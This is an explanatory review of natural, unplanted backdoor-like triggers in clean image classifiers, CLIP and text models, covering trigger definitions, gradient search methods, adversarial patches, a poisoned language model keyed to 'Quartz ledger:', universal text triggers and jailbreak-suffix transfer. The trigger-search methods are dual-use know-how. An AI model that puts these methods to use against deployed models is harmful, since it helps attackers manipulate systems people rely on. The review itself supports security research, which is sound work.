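# Naturally occurring backdoor-like triggers in models trained on clean data

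## What is a backdoor trigger, and when does a model have one that nobody planted?

A backdoor trigger is an input feature that changes a machine-learning model's behaviour in the same way when added to many different inputs. Most research is about planted triggers. An attacker tampers with a model during training, and the finished model works normally until the attacker's chosen pattern appears in an input. But researchers have also found natural triggers, which are patterns that have much the same effect in models that, as far as anyone knows, nobody tampered with. Natural triggers are a security problem because anyone who finds one can use it. They also suggest that training can tie a change in a model's behaviour to an irrelevant cue without anyone intending it.

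A model, here, is a function with many adjustable numbers. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the function's outputs match a large set of examples. The simplest kind of model is a classifier, which takes an input such as a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. After training, engineers test the classifier on photographs that were not among the examples. Its accuracy is the share it labels correctly.

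### How an attacker plants a trigger

The standard example of a backdoor trigger is a sticker on a stop sign. Suppose a self-driving car relies on a classifier of road signs. An attacker adds a sticker to the stop signs in a small share of the training photographs and changes the labels of those photographs from "stop" to "speed limit". Researchers call this poisoning. The trained classifier still labels plain stop signs correctly, because almost all the stop signs it was trained on were unaltered. But it has also learned from the altered photographs, so it misreads a real stop sign as "speed limit" when it has a sticker on it. In the version described in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the car then keeps driving. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) credits an early stop-sign attack, with a small square as the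 trigger, to Gu and colleagues in 2017.

The attacker wants the trigger to work and the model to perform on ordinary inputs about as well as it would have without the tampering. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, state both as formal requirements and say that attackers typically alter around 1% of the training examples. They also cite work in which roughly 100 altered examples were enough for models trained on data scraped from the web.

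The same method works on text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model trained to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the experimenters put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. The resulting model still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly. With the phrase in front, a successfully poisoned model agrees with the user's mistake nearly every time, and a tester would have to guess the phrase to discover this.

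### Tao and colleagues' definition

A trigger has the same effect whether or not someone planted it, so Tao and colleagues define a "backdoor vulnerability" only by how the finished model behaves. Similarly, a security hole in software counts as one whether it was put there deliberately or by mistake.

Write f for the model, x for an input and y for its correct label. The trigger is a transformation g, so that g(x) is the photograph x with the sticker on it. L is a loss, a number that grows as an output gets further from the label one compares it with, and E is an average over inputs. The model has a backdoor vulnerability if someone can find a g such that:

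- f is accurate on ordinary inputs: E[L(f(x), y)] ≤ η.
- The same g sends most inputs of a victim class ("stop") to a target class y_t ("speed limit"): E[L(f(g(x)), y_t)] ≤ τ, with the average taken over inputs of the victim class.
- A person would still classify g(x) as before: E[L(f_h(g(x)), f_h(x))] ≤ γ, where f_h stands for human judgement.

The researcher chooses the thresholds η, τ and γ, which are small numbers. Without the accuracy condition, every pattern would count as a trigger for a classifier that outputs "speed limit" for everything. The human-judgement condition rules out pasting a picture of a speed limit sign over the whole photograph, but it allows a visible trigger, such as a yellow sticker, as long as people still call the object a stop sign. A model can have a trigger without having any aims of its own. This distinguishes triggers from scheming, in which a model would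 hide its aims from its overseers in order to advance them.

Nobody can write down human judgement, f_h, as a function and run it inside a search over millions of candidate patterns. So Tao and colleagues give a second, practical version of the definition, which replaces f_h with a limit on distance: Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β. Here h converts an image into the quantities the researcher wants to compare, Φ measures the distance between two sets of them, and β is the largest distance allowed. For a sticker, h returns the image unchanged and Φ counts the changed pixels. A photo filter that tints the whole picture changes every pixel, so for filters they measure the distance between summary features of the image's style.

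Pixel distance can overstate or understate how much an image has changed to a human viewer. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation produces a large pixel distance even though people don't notice it. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) altered 100 handwritten digits by amounts that are small under standard measures, and people then read some of them as a different digit while the model's output did not change. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), a behavioural study, tested the whole family of commonly used pixel distances and several more sophisticated alternatives, and found that none of them matched human perception.

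The size limit determines which patterns count as natural triggers, so a count of them means little without it. Tao and colleagues set their limit, β, by allowing a natural trigger to be as large as the planted trigger of the same type. One type of planted attack, the "composite" attack, replaces half of the image with half of another. With a limit that large, their search succeeded 99.95% of the time on average across 20 clean classifiers, which they call unsurprising. A person might no longer say "car" when the left half of the picture is an aeroplane, and in that case the pattern meets the practical definition but not the one it was supposed to stand in for. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) give a more extreme example in *EX-RAY*, where they note that a model will very likely output the target class if a picture of that class is pasted over 80% of any image. When they let a standard scanner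 propose triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised more than 400 false alarms across 552 clean models.

### Measuring success

Experimenters rarely report τ and instead report the attack success rate, the share of test inputs that the trigger switches to the target output. For example, suppose a classifier is tested on 200 photographs of stop signs, and the target output is "speed limit". Without the sticker, it labels 196 of them "stop", one "speed limit" and three something else. With the sticker, it labels 180 "speed limit", 12 "stop" and eight "yield". The attack success rate is 180 out of 200, or 90%. The eight "yield" answers are also mistakes, but they don't count because "yield" isn't the target output.

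A trigger's success rate should be compared with how often the model predicts the target class without the trigger. In the example, that baseline is one photograph in 200, so the sticker accounts for nearly all of the effect. In a ten-class problem, however, random guessing picks the target class 10% of the time, so a success rate of 50% is a strong result but 12% is barely above chance.

Experimenters compute a trigger's success rate over the inputs it is meant to change. These are the whole test set for a universal trigger, which should send inputs of every class to the target class, and a single victim class for a class-specific trigger. Liu and colleagues describe a class-specific trigger, a small patch that resembles the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird. Pasting it into a corner of hummingbird photographs makes a clean classifier label 78% of them "junco". This is easier than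 getting the classifier to label lorries and teapots "junco" as well, because hummingbirds and juncos are already similar.

### Is a natural trigger just a universal perturbation?

Image classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly to see, to make the model get that input wrong. The attacker has to solve a new optimisation problem for each image, so an ordinary adversarial example doesn't meet the requirement that the same g work on most inputs.

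Universal adversarial perturbations do not fail it, at least not so obviously. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern v, no larger than a set bound, that changes the label of most images when added to them: P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is the share of images allowed to escape. They found such patterns for every network they tried. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes a close relative, the universal adversarial patch, as a "ghost" backdoor, present in a model that nobody has attacked. Its comparison is with planted triggers, and the main difference it draws is one of control: a saboteur can pick any pattern at all, whereas someone attacking a clean model has to take what the model offers. (A saboteur can even make a planted backdoor that works only for holders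 of a secret key, according to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), while anyone may exploit a naturally occurring weakness.)

Tao and colleagues argue that natural triggers are a broader class than universal perturbations. In their account, a universal perturbation has no particular target label, changes only the raw input, and keeps the change to any single pixel below a limit. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of their work, adds that it must be imperceptible. Their natural triggers have target labels, may be plainly visible, and include style changes and patterns whose position varies from image to image.

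Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a bound on the overall size of the change as well as a per-pixel bound. They set no target label, but the perturbed images still mostly ended up in a few "dominant labels". *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) does specify a target label and reports an attack success rate, as one would for a trigger. The definition from Tao and colleagues is still broader, because adding a fixed perturbation v is only one of many possible choices for the function g, and they describe existing work as fitting inside their framework. On that reading, a targeted universal perturbation that people overlook is a natural trigger by their definition, so the two categories overlap.

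Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, defend a sharper distinction, based on origin, for language models that work on program code. An attacker creates a universal perturbation by optimisation, and it need not correspond to anything in the world. A natural trigger, such as a variable name, comes from the training data, where it happened to occur with a particular label and the model learned it as a shortcut. The distinction is sensible, but Chen and colleagues also find their natural triggers by optimisation. They search for the string of tokens t (the fragments into which such models divide text) that minimises the loss L(f(x ⊕ t), y_t), where ⊕ means attaching t to the input x. Tao and colleagues minimise the same kind of loss, with a penalty as the pattern approaches the size limit. Park and colleagues minimise it over patterns within a fixed size. The three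 searches permit different patterns, but none of them shows where a pattern came from.

Chen and colleagues reply that their search reveals something the model had already absorbed and creates no new weakness. That may well be right, but it is a claim about causes, which the search cannot establish. Park and colleagues' results make that distinction even less clear. They built a training set in which universal perturbations supplied the only link between images and labels, trained new networks on it, and tested them on ordinary images from ten classes. The best network classified 23.2% of the images correctly, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The same experiment with perturbations made for single images gave 74.5%. Universal perturbations therefore carry some weak information about what the classes look like, and when magnified they show recognisable dog heads and birds.

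### Three grades of evidence

It seems more useful to ask what anyone has shown about a given trigger than to argue over its category. The weakest case is a pattern known only from optimisation, such as a speckled patch or a run of unrelated words that no one would write. Finding one proves that someone with the means to search can exploit the model, but it gives little reason to expect that ordinary use would set it off.

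A cue that occurs in ordinary inputs is stronger evidence. Khaddaj and colleagues show that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, output "tennis ball". They cite earlier work in which adding antlers to pictures of other things made a classifier more likely to output "deer". Such cues appear without an attacker, and Chen and colleagues warn that users may set them off by accident. The tennis ball is a slightly awkward case under Tao and colleagues' definition because the altered photograph does contain a tennis ball and a person asked for a single label might hesitate.

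The strongest evidence comes from tracing a cue to its source in the training data. Counting how often the cue and the label occur together shows that the model could have learned the link from those examples, but not that it did. Testing that requires changing the examples and retraining the model. Khaddaj and colleagues did this for a planted trigger, a red square on 1% of a set of small images. They trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data, grouped the models by how many marked images their half contained, and measured how the output on marked images changed with that number. Few people will train that many models to explain one natural trigger, but smaller experiments of the same kind are possible.

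### Competing names

Liu and colleagues wrote of "natural backdoors" in 2021. Tao and colleagues used the same term in 2022 and had switched to "inherent backdoors" by 2024. The evaluators of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that commissioned and tested methods for detecting planted triggers, object to the noun. In the programme's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan", on the grounds that "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate the model. A clean model may be brittle, or may lean on a spurious feature, without anyone having made use of the fact. For a programme that scores detectors on telling sabotaged models from clean ones, this is a practical matter, since a detector that flags a clean model has made a false accusation. (They don't quite stick to it. The executive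 summary still has "Natural Trojans".)

Their definition is also looser than Tao and colleagues'. A natural vulnerability is one or more input features that, when altered in a specific way, change the model's label to any wrong label without changing the true class. Their example is a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. It labels a military base with a pitch as a school, so an army that knew this could build a pitch to cause the error.

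*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) uses "natural" in a different sense. Its "natural backdoor datasets" are collections of unedited photographs in which some everyday object appears alongside many others. An experimenter creates a trigger by relabeling some of the photographs, for example by changing "table" to "chair" for the pictures of a table with a pencil on it, and then training a model on them. The pencil was in the pictures naturally, but the trigger is planted because the experimenter linked the pencil to "chair".

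### What "clean" rules out

Tao and colleagues call a model clean if its makers trained it in the normal way, on data that no adversary had manipulated. This rules out both tampering with the training process and inserting examples to create a trigger. Clean data may still contain mislabelled pictures, unbalanced samples (such as one in which every cow stands on grass) and any amount of other bad data, which is where one would look for the source of a natural trigger.

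Researchers also often presume that training data is "clean". Tao and colleagues downloaded their models from sources they trusted, such as the official website of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit. Relying on a trusted source is reasonable for classifiers trained on well-known, curated image collections, but it gives less assurance for models trained on web text, where, as Reese and colleagues admit, the quantity of data all but guarantees that nobody can check every example. Even checking every example might not show whether the data is clean. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats, kept the correct labels, and got a classifier whose output shifted towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. Someone who found many cats in hats in a training set, and didn't know how they got there, could not tell from the pictures whether an attacker had added them or they had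 occurred naturally.

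## What triggers have been found in image classifiers trained on clean data?

Tao and colleagues searched 40 public image classifiers and found at least one natural trigger in each. Their search builds on two earlier attacks, which showed that a single pattern can make a clean classifier mislabel most images.

### Universal perturbations and the toaster sticker

The first attack is the universal adversarial perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built theirs from 10,000 training photographs. They started with a blank pattern, v, and went through the photographs one by one. If adding v didn't change a photograph's label, they computed the smallest further change that would, added it to v, and trimmed v back to the size limit. In one version of the experiment, no pixel could change by more than 10, while the brightest pixel of a typical photograph is around 250.

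They then added the finished patterns to 50,000 photographs that had not been used to make them. This changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on which of six networks they tested. A pattern made for one network, VGG-19, also changed more than half of the labels in each of the other five. When they repeated the procedure on a single network with the photographs in a different order, they got a very different pattern that also worked, so one clean network can have many of these weaknesses.

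A universal perturbation covers the whole picture, which makes it hard to use outside a computer. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a sticker instead. They looked for the patch p that makes the target class as likely as possible on average, over many photographs x, positions l and transformations t such as rotation and scaling:

maximise E[log Pr(target | A(p, x, l, t))]

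An adversarial patch is an image optimized to make a classifier output a chosen class when the patch is added to a photograph. Averaging over positions and angles during optimization makes the patch work wherever someone puts it. In one demonstration, VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. After researchers printed a patch aimed at the class "toaster" and laid it on the table, VGG16 classified a new photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same size, worked much less well.

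Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits the one-label setup of image classification. A photograph may show several objects, but the classifier has to give one label, so it learns to pick the object that stands out most. The patch stands out more than any real object. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) makes the same point as a criticism: the attack works partly by adding a toaster that is very convincing to the network, if not to people, and that overrides everything else in the scene. Brown and colleagues expected a system that labels each object separately to label the patch a toaster and still find the banana. Some of the power of patch triggers therefore comes from the one-label rule. This also applies to the patches that Tao and colleagues found later, since their classifiers also give one label per picture.

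### How the search works

Tao and colleagues collected 11 published ways of planting a trigger in an image classifier. For each, they used a four-step search to check whether clean models already contain a trigger of the same form.

First, they write the trigger as a formula with adjustable numbers, θ. One formula covers triggers that change pixels directly:

g(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, δ is a pattern of colours, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The pattern leaves the original pixel unchanged where m is 0, overlays it faintly where m is 0.2, and replaces it where m is 1. A second formula, for changes of style, uses an existing network to turn the picture into a list of features, a small adjustable layer to alter those features, and another network to turn the result back into a picture.

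Second, they choose a target class and collect a small set of ordinary images, typically 300 for an ImageNet classifier and 100 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes.

Third, they compute a loss with two terms:

E[L(f(g(x)), y_t)] + λ · k · [Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) / β]^b

The first term is large when the classifier fails to give the target label y_t. The second term penalizes changing the picture too much. It divides the size of the change, Φ, by the limit, β, and raises the ratio to a power b greater than 1. If b were 10, the penalty would be about a thousandth as large for a change half the size of the limit as for one at the limit, and six times as large for a change 20% over it. The trigger can therefore grow with little penalty until it nears the limit. The constants λ and k set how much the penalty counts.

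Fourth, they adjust θ in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss, until the loss stops falling. Then they apply the finished trigger to the whole test set and measure its attack success rate. The procedure requires access to the model's internals because the direction of each step depends on the model's parameters.

The 11 planted attacks fall into four classes according to what β limits. A patch can change pixels by any amount but must be small, so β limits the number of changed pixels. Warping and noise change nearly every pixel, so β limits the total distance between the original and altered images. For overlays, β limits the overlay's maximum strength. For photo filters and restyling, β limits the change in the features that a separate network extracts from the image.

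### What the search found

The researchers randomly selected 20 of the 36 ImageNet classifiers on PyTorch's official site and 20 of the 32 CIFAR-10 classifiers in two popular public collections. The 40 models cover 34 network designs. Random selection rules out the possibility that the researchers picked models they knew to be fragile.

For VGG16, the search produced a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image. When the patch was pasted onto all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, VGG16 assigned 93.82% of them to a single class. Without the patch, the expected share would be about 0.1%, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Results on the other ImageNet models were similar, with nearly all the universal patches sending more than 80% of images to one class.

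For CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues report a success rate for every model and trigger type. These are the averages over the 20 models for universal triggers:

| What the search limits | Trigger | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels | Patch: a fixed block of pixels | 88.3% |
| | Dynamic: a block whose pattern and position vary with the picture | 83.6% |
| | Input-aware: scattered pixels whose shape and colour vary with the picture | 57.7% |
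| | Composite: half of another picture | 99.95% |
| Total distance between the pictures | Warping: a slight bending of lines | 31.5% |
| | Invisible: faint noise over the whole picture | 95.5% |
| Strength of an overlay | Blend: a faint second picture or random pattern | 86.4% |
| | Reflection: an imitation of reflections in glass | 79.7% |
| | Stripes: a faint wave pattern | 68.7% |
| Change in extracted features | Filter: a photo filter | 68.0% |
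| | Restyling: for example, sunrise lighting | 89.8% |

Patches were the most consistent of the triggers that leave most of the image unchanged. They worked on 75.9% of test images even in the least vulnerable of the 20 models.

Tao and colleagues also looked for a kind of trigger that no attacker had planted before. They used a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of fine and coarse waves, and searched for a fixed change to those waves. The trigger they found looks a little like raindrops or ripples on water. With it added, the 20 CIFAR-10 models classified an average of 89.4% of pictures as the chosen class.

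### How much the success rates prove

The composite trigger has the highest success rate in the table, 99.95%, but it is also the least informative type because it replaces half of the picture. That figure is best left out of any estimate of how vulnerable clean classifiers are.

In dynamic and input-aware triggers, g is a small neural network that draws a new pattern for each picture. One such network made a clean ImageNet classifier label every cat in the test "bird". Formally this is one trigger, because a single function g produces all the patterns, but in practice it comes close to making a separate adversarial example for each picture, which the requirement of a single trigger was supposed to exclude. Fixed patches, overlays and filters don't have this problem.

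The table also shows only the highest success rate among the five or six randomly chosen target classes that the researchers tried for each model and trigger type. This figure is useful for judging the risk from an attacker, who can choose the easiest target, but it overstates how well a trigger works for a typical target. Results for class-specific patches suggest how large the difference can be. In the 2022 version of their study, Tao and colleagues list an average success rate of 94.5% on CIFAR-10 for class-specific patches, compared with 88.3% for universal patches. Yet they report that class-specific patches generally did worse than universal ones across all the class pairs they tried. The most likely explanation is that the table of class-specific patches also shows only the best pair for each model.

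Target selection matters less for universal patches on ImageNet, where nearly every target gave a high success rate. Photo filters and restyling were less dependable on ImageNet, and for some models the search found no universal trigger of this type.

Warping is the only trigger type in the table that clearly fails. Tao and colleagues conclude that clean models have no triggers of this type, and suggest that this is because such twisted lines don't occur in the real world. Their figures are slightly less clear-cut, since 31.5% is well above the chance level of about 10%, and the rate reached 46.4% on one model. The effect is real but too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker.

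The conference version reports 315 triggers in 54 models (40 image classifiers and 14 language models). The 2022 version gives the same total for 56 models, including two that analyse computer code. Both versions say that every model had at least one trigger, so dropping two models should have lowered the total by at least two. Either the counting method changed or one of the totals is slightly off. The discrepancy matters little, because the total mostly reflects how many trigger types and targets the researchers tried. The same caution applies to their comparison with three existing scanners, which found 24, 53 and 65 triggers in the same models. All of those were patches, the form these scanners look for.

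It is well established that nearly every standard classifier searched for a small, fixed patch that works on most pictures has one. It is safe to assume that people would still give a photograph the same label with a patch covering 0.9% of it, but much less safe to assume this for a restyled picture.

### Does the hour of day mislead a satellite-image classifier?

An optimiser produced almost all of these triggers, and no camera would record such patterns by chance. The final report of the TrojAI programme describes a search for cues that already occur in ordinary pictures. Reese and colleagues sort a set of labelled pictures by an incidental attribute, such as cloud cover, and check whether the classifier makes more mistakes at one value of the attribute than at another.

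Let M be 1 when the classifier gets a picture wrong and 0 when it gets it right. Let Y be the true class and Z the incidental attribute. Their measure is the average causal effect of changing Z from z′ to z while the true class stays fixed at y:

E[M | do(Z = z), Y = y] − E[M | do(Z = z′), Y = y]

The expression do(Z = z) means setting the attribute Z to z and changing nothing else. This is not the same as selecting pictures that already have Z = z, because those pictures may also differ in other ways. Cloudy pictures of airports, for example, may come mostly from rainy countries with smaller airports.

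Reese and colleagues could not photograph the same places again under different conditions, so they assume that the incidental attributes are independent of the true class and of one another, which they call a strong but common assumption. Under it, selecting pictures gives the same result as intervening, and the causal effect is the difference between two error rates.

A difference between error rates can arise by chance when there are few pictures, so they divide it by its expected random variation. With error rates p and p′ in groups of n and n′ pictures, and p* the error rate of both groups together, the score is:

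S = (p − p′) / √[p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 20 of 200 pictures of military bases taken within a certain hour and 720 of 1,800 taken at other times. The error rates are 10% and 40%, and S is about −8.3. With ten times as many pictures and the same error rates, S would be about −26. A large score therefore means that the difference is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but the difference itself may be small.

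Reese and colleagues tried this on a vision transformer that they had trained to recognise about 60 kinds of place in satellite pictures, with 67% accuracy. The pictures came from *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017), a public collection of more than a million that records when and where a satellite took each one. Reese and colleagues tested hour of day, month, cloud cover and UTM zone (one of 60 north–south strips, each 6 degrees of longitude wide). For each attribute, they split the pictures into those inside some window of values and those outside it, and kept the window with the most extreme score.

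For the class "military facility", the most extreme window for the hour of day was 8:00 to 9:00, with a score of −14.3. For location, it was zones 36 to 40, with a score of −15.5. The report calls the hour "a significant natural vulnerability" for this class. But its discussion of the zones explains that a negative score means fewer errors inside the window, so by the same formula, the classifier recognises military facilities unusually well between 8:00 and 9:00. An army trying to hide a base would therefore benefit if satellites photographed it outside that hour, when they take most of their images. The report doesn't give the error rates behind the scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

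Choosing the best of many windows inflates the scores. The hour of day has 288 possible windows, since a window can start at any of 24 hours and last from one to 12 hours. The other three attributes bring the total to nearly 2,000 splits per class, or more than 100,000 across all classes. With that many comparisons, scores of 4 would occur by chance even if the attributes had no effect. But under the usual normal approximation, the chance of any score above 5.5 is less than 1 in 200, so chance would not produce a score of 14.

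That calculation treats every picture as a separate piece of evidence, but many pictures show the same place. Only about a fifth of the places in Christie and colleagues' collection have a single picture, and some have as many as 41. If the classifier recognises a base in one picture, it will probably recognise it in the others too. If pictures came in groups of ten that the classifier always got right or wrong together, the score of −14.3 would shrink to about −4.5, which a search over 100,000 comparisons could well produce by chance. Real pictures are less alike than that, and most places have fewer than ten. The difference is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the score suggests.

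The assumption of independence is the more serious weakness. Christie and colleagues trained one model on the records alone, without the pictures, partly to measure how biased their collection was. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more members of a class and raises fewer false alarms. The model scored 0.426 on military facilities, against an average of 0.193 over all classes. A standard network that saw only the pictures scored 0.509 on military facilities. The records include image size, camera angle, time and place, so the hour may account for little of the model's score. Still, these incidental attributes together predict the class nearly as well as the pictures do, so they are hardly independent of it.

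The attributes are also unlikely to be independent of one another. The collection records time in UTC, and imaging satellites tend to pass over any given place at about the same local time, so the UTC hour of a picture is a rough guide to its longitude. Zones 36 to 40 run from 30 to 60 degrees east, a strip that includes much of the Middle East and East Africa, where solar time is two to four hours ahead of UTC. If the satellites pass in the late morning, pictures stamped between 8:00 and 9:00 come largely from in or near that strip. Unless Reese and colleagues converted the times to local time, their two most extreme scores for military facilities may reflect a single finding about that region. Perhaps the bases there are large, isolated and easy to recognise, and the hour itself might have no effect.

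Since the collection has repeated views of many places, a better test would be to compare pictures of the same base taken at different hours. Until someone does that, the study is best read as a source of candidate triggers, and Reese and colleagues themselves describe it as exploratory. It also counts any wrong answer as an error, so even a confirmed effect would show that the classifier is less reliable under some conditions, not that a cue switches it to a particular output.

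### The apple labelled "iPod"

A clearer example of a trigger that needs no optimiser comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures together with text. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the best match from a list of written labels. Goh and colleagues (2021) found, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, that CLIP can label a picture by the writing in it instead of the object it shows. CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a handwritten note saying "iPod" stuck to it. When they wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP assigned 95.5% confidence to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat".

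Other words and symbols can also change CLIP's classification. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the word "pizza" made CLIP classify a dog as a pizza, and that several dollar signs made it classify a poodle as a piggy bank. One unit in CLIP responds both to pictures of piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so the dollar signs send the rest of the network much the same signal as a real piggy bank would. OpenAI traces the weakness to this kind of abstraction, in which one unit responds both to a thing and to the symbols for it. The abstraction is also part of what makes CLIP useful, since it helps CLIP recognise an object from a photograph, a drawing or its name.

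These triggers fit the definition of a backdoor vulnerability well. The same word has the same effect on different objects, and a person would still see the apple as an apple. Anyone can make one with a pen. They could also be activated without an attacker, because photographs often include words on shop signs, packaging and T-shirts. Unlike a speckled patch, the word has an obvious connection to the output, because in pictures with captions, the word "iPod" is good evidence of an iPod.

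Part of the error comes from the list of labels. CLIP had to choose one, and the list did not include "an apple with a note saying iPod". It makes the mistake much less often when the labels are more descriptive. The toaster sticker caused a similar problem, because the classifier also had to give one answer for a scene containing two things. The published examples date from 2021 and come from the second-smallest CLIP model built on one standard network design, so they are weak evidence of how often today's far larger vision-language models would make the same mistake.

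## Which words and tokens flip language and code models that nobody poisoned?

Adding a single ordinary word, such as "nobody" or "tomatoes", to an input flips most predictions of one class in some text classifiers trained on clean data. Making a clean model write a particular word is much harder, and researchers who tried this on code models usually succeeded less than 10% of the time. Language models also have a weakness that image classifiers lack, because their vocabularies contain strings that hardly appeared in their training data.

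### How to search for a trigger made of words

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Open models have vocabularies of roughly 32,000 to 262,000 tokens.

A search can improve an image patch by changing each pixel slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. Tokens can't be adjusted this way, since no token is 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". Trying every possible trigger is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens.

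Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found a way round this. They put a dummy trigger, such as "the the the", in front of a batch of examples. Then they compute the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change if each number in a trigger token's embedding rose slightly. For every token in the vocabulary, they use the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if that token replaced the current one:

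(e′ − e) · ∇L

Here e is the embedding of the current token, e′ is the embedding of the candidate, and ∇L is the gradient averaged over the batch. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the current token is at (1, 0), and the gradient is (0.5, −2). Switching to a token at (0, 1) changes the embedding by (−1, 1), so the loss should change by −0.5 − 2 = −2.5. Switching to a token at (2, 0) should raise the loss by 0.5, so the first candidate is better.

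The estimate takes so little compute that they can make it for the whole vocabulary, but it is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one word for another is a large change. So they run the model on the most promising candidates, keep those that actually lower the loss, and repeat with new batches. Chen and colleagues search for triggers in code models using a method derived from this one.

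### The word that broke an inference benchmark

Wallace and colleagues found a one-word trigger for models that do natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a statement, such as "A man is playing a guitar on stage", and a second sentence, called the hypothesis, then decides whether the hypothesis follows from the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. On hypotheses that do follow, three models trained on a standard dataset were right about 90% of the time. With the word "nobody" added to the front of the hypothesis, all three were right 0.5% of the time or less. The search for triggers had used only two of the models, so the word also worked on a model that wasn't used to find it.

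"Nobody" is a slightly unfair trigger, though, because a person might also read the ungrammatical "Nobody a man is playing an instrument" as a denial and answer "contradiction". "Championship" doesn't suggest a denial, yet it cut accuracy on the same examples to below 1% in all three models. The triggers had much less effect when the hypothesis really did contradict the statement. On those examples, the five best trigger words lowered accuracy by an average of only 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. "Nobody" is also the word most strongly associated with "contradiction" in the training data, which suggests that the trigger came from that association.

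For a classifier of film reviews, the researchers barred words that express an opinion, such as "amazing", because adding them might change what a review means. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Longer triggers worked better, with one word cutting accuracy to 46% and ten words cutting it to 13%. No reviewer would write this phrase by accident, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which looks for more natural-sounding triggers, notes that simple checks can catch such strings.

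They also attacked models that answer questions by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. The trigger contained the false answer, for example "new york" surrounded by odd fragments such as "where they". Placing it before a paragraph made the model answer "new york" to nearly half of all "where" questions. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" and keeping the fragments worked just as well, so the fragments caused much of the effect.

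The same method worked on GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues looked for a prefix that would make it write racist text whatever the user typed next. They found a nearly nonsensical six-token string that included the name of an ethnic group. Of 100 samples generated after this prefix, 63% contained an explicitly racist statement, compared with 2% when the prompt was only the group's name.

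### Do these triggers work on chat models?

Someone who can't see inside a model has to find a trigger on another model and hope it also works on the target. Wallace and colleagues' triggers often did. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported similar success with nonsense strings that make chat models comply with harmful requests, which led people to believe that such strings work on almost any model.

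Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this belief on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. It was poorest for chat models trained for safety on comparisons between better and worse answers, and searching directly on one of these models often failed too. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack. Triggers did not transfer reliably even between the smaller and larger versions of Llama 2, a chat model from Meta. Meade and colleagues claim only that this search doesn't reliably find transferable triggers, which may still exist. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't measure how safe current assistants are.

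### "Tomatoes" and other review words

Tao and colleagues repeated their image experiment on text. They downloaded 14 clean classifiers from a popular public collection. Ten label film reviews as positive or negative, and four sort news stories into four topics. For each classifier, they built triggers from 40 or 80 examples and tested them on the full test set.

They report that all 14 models had a trigger of at most ten words with a success rate above 80%. In their appendix, however, they write only that "most" of the triggers for the review classifiers reached 80%, so there may be an exception or two. One word flipped 84.8% of reviews in one model, and four words flipped more than 94% in three others. For news stories, two to six words gave success rates above 90%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four topics.

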